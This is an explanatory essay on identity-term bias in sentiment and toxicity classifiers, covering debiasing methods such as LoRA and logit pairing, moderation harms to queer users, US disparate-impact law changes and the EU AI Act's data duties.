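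The quickest remedy is to patch the cases that people complain about. In a simple word-count model, a developer can set the weight of "gay" to zero. With the weights calculated from the Wikipedia data, this lowers the score of "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" from 80% to 24%. The score is still well above the average of 9.6% because "lesbian" keeps its weight unless people complain about that word too. The patch also prevents the model from using "gay" as evidence when the word is an insult.

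Users of a language model can change its instructions, even though a neural network has no single weight for "gay" that a developer could set to zero. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested changing the instructions on the four hate speech classifiers whose answers depended on the group mentioned. Two of them, Hy4 and DeepSeek, were more likely to miss hatred of women than the same statement about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. The models tended to treat "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group.

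The researchers then added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The differences fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and adding it made Hy4 miss hateful statements about immigrants that the model had previously caught; its output sometimes gave this omission as the reason.

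Developers can also train a finished model a little further. In the 2025 study *PRIDE*, Menke and Hagendorff tried two methods that need little computation on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, in this study about 0.04% of the original number. Soft-prompt tuning trains only a few vectors, here ten, that the model receives before the user's text. The study used 3.1 million sentences from American news articles on queer subjects as training data.

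They measured bias with the pairs of hostile sentences described earlier. A score of 50 means the model assigns the sentence the same probability whether it is about queer people or about straight or cisgender people.

| Model | Sexual orientation, before | Sexual orientation, after LoRA | Gender identity, before | Gender identity, after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.5 | 43.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
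| Mistral 7B | 79.4 | 44.4 | 86.8 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.2 | 33.8 | 74.9 | 21.1 |

For sexual orientation, LoRA lowered the average scores by 20 to 40 points. Soft prompts had little effect, and Mistral's average moved from 79.4 to 79.3. Menke and Hagendorff note that soft prompts may work better with larger models or more carefully chosen settings.

A lower score is an improvement only until it reaches 50, which is neutral. Gemma's average for gender identity went from 25 points above neutral to 29 points below it, so it ended slightly farther from neutral than it started. Averages also hide differences between terms. Llama's score for "transgender" rose from 80.5 to 84.7, even though its average for gender identity fell.

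A lower score also does not mean that a model would rate sentiment more fairly. Extra training on news can make a hostile sentence less probable without changing how the model rates a hotel review. News about queer people often concerns discrimination or violence, so the training could even strengthen the link between "transgender" and unhappy events. Menke and Hagendorff would have had to compare the models' sentiment scores before and after the training to find out whether LoRA made them fairer.

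### Does correction cost accuracy?

Several experiments found that correcting bias barely reduced performance. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, every model had nearly the same AUC on the ordinary test. Schäfer and colleagues also kept F1 at 0.63 to 0.64 with adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to identify the group from the main model's internal vectors and trains the main model to make this harder.

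In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on 160,000 news comments and tested two corrections. One gave comments from rare groups more weight, and the other, called Group DRO, kept raising the weight of whichever group had the largest errors. Both corrections lowered overall AUC, from 0.940 to 0.926 and 0.928.

Both corrections worked as intended. Before correction, the model scored toxic comments that mentioned no group above harmless comments about gay people or lesbians 80% of the time. Giving extra weight to rare groups raised this to 92%. But the model then scored toxic comments about white people above harmless comments that mentioned no group 83% of the time, down from 95%, so it became more likely to miss abuse of a group that the correction covered.

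These results can be reconciled. Only about 0.5% of the Wikipedia comments contain "gay", so a model can get much worse at recognising attacks on gay people with little effect on its overall accuracy. Similarly, the strongest correction tested by Garg and colleagues left AUC unchanged but widened the differences between identity terms in how much toxicity the model caught, from 0.082 to 0.112. A correction is also likely to lower overall performance somewhat on an ordinary test set, where the shortcut improves scores. An overall figure can therefore understate or overstate the harm a correction does to the people concerned.

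Surana also found that the corrections produced a few very confident mistakes. The uncorrected model gave no harmless comment about gay people or lesbians a score above 0.99, but the model with extra weight for rare groups gave 4.3% of them such a score. That is apparently only four comments, so the rate is uncertain. These mistakes matter because a website might delete comments with such high scores without having a moderator check them.

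Removing identity information should do less harm in most sentiment analysis than in toxicity classification. A toxicity classifier may need information about whom a comment attacks, but a sentiment classifier can usually detect whether a guest liked the breakfast without using the guest's sexuality.

### Terms that nobody listed

Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing all start from a list of identity terms. Garg and colleagues kept 12 terms off the list to see whether the benefits extended to them. In harmless comments, replacing one of these terms changed the uncorrected model's score by 0.091 on average. The change was 0.090 with blindness, 0.087 with augmentation and 0.076 with the strongest logit pairing. Logit pairing almost eliminated the score differences between listed terms but reduced those between unlisted terms by only about 16%.

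Garg and colleagues correctly conclude that logit pairing generalises better than blindness, but this may make logit pairing seem more effective than it is. When they applied the penalty only to harmless comments, the average change for unlisted terms was 0.095, slightly worse than with no correction.

Schäfer and colleagues tested a harder case by removing every comment about religion from the training data. The uncorrected classifier had an F1 of 0.57 on comments about religion. Adversarial training raised this to 0.59 when the second classifier was trained to identify particular groups, such as women or Black people. It did not help when the second classifier was trained only to detect whether a comment mentioned any group. The researchers ran each version once, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

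Methods that use group labels instead of word lists, such as MinDiff, can also cover comments that refer to a group indirectly. But someone still has to decide which groups to label and find enough examples of each. Surana left Hindus and atheists out of the reported results because the test set had fewer than 50 comments about each. Developers can at least check how far a correction extends by leaving some known terms off the list and testing the model on them afterwards, as Garg and colleagues did.

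## Harm and responsibility when nobody intended the bias

Somebody has to notice a model's bias before it can be corrected, and a developer can follow normal practice throughout without noticing it. A hypothetical developer has three months to build a sentiment analyser for hotel reviews. Labelled reviews are expensive, so she uses a public collection in which few guests mention being gay. She labels each review by the majority vote of three raters, because a single rater can make mistakes. Her collection is small, so she adds word embeddings that other developers have used for years. She tests the analyser on a tenth of the reviews, which she kept out of training, finds that it gets 93% right, and releases it.

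A colleague would probably approve a developer's decisions to use existing word embeddings, settle labels by majority vote and test the sentiment analyser on held-out reviews. But the training reviews use "gay" too rarely to give the word a reliable weight, so it keeps the negative associations of its embedding. The majority vote overrules the one rater who recognises "sickening" as praise. The held-out reviews mention gay guests too rarely for either error to affect the test result much. Nobody involved has to dislike gay people for this to happen, and a more tolerant developer who made the same decisions would get the same analyser.

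Goyal and colleagues write that models fail unequally across groups, which creates inequity even though nobody intends it. They add that the groups that already suffer most are often hurt more, because some groups receive more toxic comments than others. The word counts show one way this happens. When abuse in the training data names a group, the classifier becomes more likely to flag that group's own harmless comments.

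### One score, several kinds of harm

The harm a biased score does depends on how people use it, which is why Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased model from an unfair use of one. To put numbers on their example of comments containing "gay", suppose a news site receives 1,000 comments overnight. Its toxicity classifier scores 80 of them above 0.8, including ten harmless comments that contain the word.

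If the site deletes every comment that scores above 0.8, those ten comments disappear, and their writers may stop discussing the subject there. Suppose instead that moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, and get through 100 an hour. The ten comments appear within the first hour, while the average comment below 0.8 waits more than five hours, so the same scores put everyone else at a disadvantage. If the moderators publish the whole batch at the end, everyone waits ten hours and the bias makes no difference.

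A site could also publish low-scoring comments immediately and hold the rest for a moderator. The ten comments would then still appear, but late, perhaps after the discussion had moved on.

Human moderators can also make allowances for a bias they know about, which an automatic filter does not do. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, *The New York Times* ran its own test of Perspective and told its human moderators the results. AlgorithmWatch expected automated moderation to increase because of laws that give platforms 24 hours to remove hate speech, so laws meant to protect minorities could also silence some of them.

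The effects of a biased sentiment score vary just as much. If a hotel chain averages the scores of 50,000 reviews, a score of -0.4 for the few that say "I'm homosexual" would barely change the average. A company that answers its unhappiest customers first might answer gay customers sooner. A travel site that puts the most positive reviews at the top would rank gay customers' reviews lower. If a call centre grades its staff by the sentiment of their calls, the biased score harms the employee who took the call.

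Deleted comments and lower grades are allocative harms, but a system can also do representational harm by demeaning a group. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, which was plainly harmful even though nobody lost a job over it. Google's developers blamed a shortage of Black faces in the training data. The company stopped the app from labelling anything as a primate, and in 2023 the app still could not identify gorillas.

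A remedy for one kind of harm may do little for the other. A human moderator can approve a harmless comment that a model has wrongly flagged, but moderation does not help someone who types "I'm gay" into a public demo and sees a negative score.

There is much less evidence that biased sentiment scores have harmed people than that the scores are biased. Thompson, Ungless and colleagues, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad all measured scores, but none traced a score to a decision about a person. Speer's analyser ranked real Mexican restaurants too low. This is closer to evidence of harm, but it does not show that any restaurant lost customers. Such harm would be hard to document, because people seldom learn that a company has scored their words.

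The evidence about toxicity classifiers is stronger but has a similar gap. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that current moderation services flag legitimate speech, but it did not count deleted comments. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) reports that GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, is concerned about biased training data and the suppression of legitimate speech. Those concerns are reasonable, but they do not show how often either problem causes harm.

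### Drag queens and white nationalists

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examines whom automatic moderation might harm. The study used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by 80 prominent American drag queens who had appeared on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race*. It also scored tweets by a handful of white nationalists and other public figures, and calculated an average for each account.

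The drag queens' average scores ranged from about 17% to 38%, and the white nationalists' from about 21% to 29%. Many drag queens scored higher than white nationalists. In one tweet, Darienne Lake says how proud she is of "this bitch", a friend appearing on *American Idol*. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, because the context cancels the insult. Some queer people use it to bond and to prepare each other for real hostility.

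The two ranges overlap, and the highest of 80 averages would probably exceed the highest of a handful even if the groups were similar. The result is therefore weaker than some descriptions suggest. Goyal and colleagues say it shows that Perspective is more likely to score *non-toxic* tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by white supremacists, but the averages include all of an account's tweets, toxic or not.

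An average also does not show how many tweets a website would delete. If an account averaged 38%, a deletion threshold of 80% would remove nothing if every tweet scored 38%, but it would remove a third of the tweets if that third scored close to 100% and the rest scored low. Dias Oliva and colleagues ran the tweets through Perspective themselves, so their results show what could happen if a platform relied on it, not what Twitter did.

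The comparison also partly tests Perspective's definition of toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A politely worded argument for racial segregation may deserve a fairly low score for rudeness, so a website that wants to remove racism needs a classifier for racism.

The drag queens' tweets may also fit this definition when a stranger reads them. Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* that, without context, an annotator may be unable to tell such a tweet from real rudeness. Even someone new to the drag community might mistake mock impoliteness for malice. On Twitter, a joke meant for friends can also reach people who know nothing about the writer or the friends.

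Díaz and colleagues argue that moderation should consider what offensive language does to people instead of treating offensiveness as a fixed property of words, and they do not conclude that the high scores are acceptable. Knowing the convention and consenting to it isn't enough, because two homophobes exchanging slurs about gay people could meet both conditions. Díaz and colleagues would tolerate offensive language only when someone can verify that it does no harm.

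A classifier that receives one tweet at a time has almost none of this information, so the error is harder to correct than the one with "gay", which Jigsaw reduced by adding a few thousand harmless passages. Training on more tweets by drag queens would help a model recognise the style, but not judge whether a particular insult was welcome. A website that chooses to delete tweets without checking the context is therefore partly responsible for the jokes it wrongly deletes.

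### Disparate impact in the United States

Someone who loses a job because of a biased score can rarely show that anybody meant to discriminate, so it matters whether the law requires intent. American law recognises claims for disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race, and for disparate impact. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an employer can be liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, if a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

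The Supreme Court adopted this reading in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for better jobs. The requirements excluded many Black workers without measuring ability to do the work. The court held that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" such requirements. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

Suppose an employer uses a sentiment analyser to screen applicants' written answers. The analyser passes 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, perhaps because it mistakes features of African American English for anger. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a pass rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 42/60, or 70%, which is below that threshold.

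Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the traditional test for disparate impact, which does not consider the employer's motives at any stage. Applicants must first show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose. Applicants can still win if they show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

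Research on correcting bias could help applicants with the last step. They would have a strong example of a less discriminatory alternative if they could show that another version of the analyser was just as accurate but less affected by dialect, much as Garg and colleagues did for toxicity classifiers and identity terms.

The federal government has been retreating from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against it. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory. In a legal opinion published in June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate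 by race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while applicants have to identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer.

The Transportation Department also announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department made the same change for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October, the health department had issued a final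 rule dropping disparate impact (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

The effect of these changes depends on who else can sue. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing for employers, says that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts. Workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The rules for transport, schools and health care are more vulnerable because they rest on Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI, so enforcement depended heavily on the agencies.

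Husch Blackwell also summarises a reply by former EEOC leaders, who call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. They warn that the opinion could encourage employers to use AI screening tools without checking that the tools measure anything relevant to the job.

The Justice Department's concern about race-based decisions applies more strongly to some remedies than others. An employer who lowered the pass mark for Black applicants would treat people differently by race, which Title VII forbids for employment tests. Replacing the analyser with one that does not misclassify dialect as anger would make the scores more accurate and keep the same pass mark for everybody.

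None of this is much help to someone whose comment is removed, because Title VII applies to employment and American law generally leaves private websites free to decide which comments they publish.

### Indirect discrimination and the AI Act in the European Union

European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination, which does not require intent. It occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

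In 2020, a court in Bologna applied this idea to a system that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. Riders who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time dropped in the ranking whatever their reason, so the system penalised those who had joined a strike. The court found the system discriminatory because it ignored the reasons for absences, even though the same rule applied to every rider.

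EU directives prohibit discrimination by ethnic origin in employment, education, and goods and services, but they prohibit discrimination by sexual orientation only in employment and training. They would cover a sentiment analyser that rejected gay job applicants, but probably not one that ranked gay guests' hotel reviews lower on a page. Many member states have broader laws.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates how developers of high-risk systems prepare their data, so it can apply before anyone suffers a loss. Developers must manage where the data comes from and how people label and clean it. They must also look for gaps and for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and address them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose.

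The duty to look for bias matters because a classifier can learn to flag the word "gay" even from perfectly representative data. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive information such as people's ethnicity or sexual orientation to detect and correct bias, which could help with corrections that require group labels.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a sentiment analyser falls under them depends on its use:

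| Use of the analyser | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Averaging hotel reviews | Not high-risk |
| Moderating comments on a website | Not high-risk |
| Screening written job applications | High-risk |
| Grading call centre staff by transcripts of their calls | High-risk |

The Act's separate rules for emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not from the meaning of a text. The call centre in the table may therefore analyse transcripts if it meets the high-risk requirements, but it may not infer its workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

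An employer that buys a general-purpose analyser and uses it to screen applicants can take on the developer's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose. The original developer must then cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This makes the company that chose the risky use responsible, but it may have no access to the training data it is supposed to examine.

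### Are developers at fault?

In its 2017 apology, Google presented the scores as a mistake by a company trying to avoid bias. This view has some merit, because the decisions that lead to such errors are standard practice, and a developer cannot foresee every use of a general tool or every word people use for themselves. Correcting one error can also cause another, such as missing more abuse. Jigsaw published evidence about its own model, Perspective, and harsh blame might discourage developers from doing the same.

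However, people can be at fault for harm they did not intend, as when a driver causes an accident by not checking a mirror. The interviewee in Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) accepts that developers usually have the best of intentions but thinks they should consider the consequences before releasing a system. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for carelessness in 1947. Someone is negligent if

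B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

A developer can test for this bias in a minute by comparing the model's scores for "I'm gay" and "I'm straight", and testing a few hundred such pairs might take a day. For a service with thousands of customers, even a small chance of systematic errors would justify that work. Correcting the model is harder, especially if the correction makes it miss abuse, so a developer who tests for bias and publishes the remaining errors is much less open to blame than one who never tests.

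Developers also gained more reason to expect harm over time. When Google released its analyser in July 2016, few developers tested for this problem. By October 2017, Caliskan and colleagues had published their work on biased word embeddings in *Science*, and users had complained publicly about similar scores from Perspective, another Google product. Google had good reason by then to test its analyser, although perhaps not enough time to correct it. A developer who releases an untested analyser today has a much weaker excuse.

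It is harder to decide whose losses to count. A hotel chain pays for the analyser, but a guest whose review it misclassifies is not the developer's customer and may never learn of the error. If the developer counts only losses to paying customers, L may be too small to justify even a cheap test. The moral case for testing depends on counting the guest's loss too. In hiring, disparate impact law also gives employers a financial reason to count the losses of rejected applicants.

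Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems responsible for it. In this case, the work divides fairly naturally between developer and customer. The developer is best placed to test the model across groups, and the customer is best placed to decide whether a wrong score will delete a comment or only change the order in which moderators read it. This division works only if the customer knows the model's weaknesses. Google declined to say how it had trained its analyser, and a developer who withholds that information has a weaker case for blaming customers who misuse the scores.
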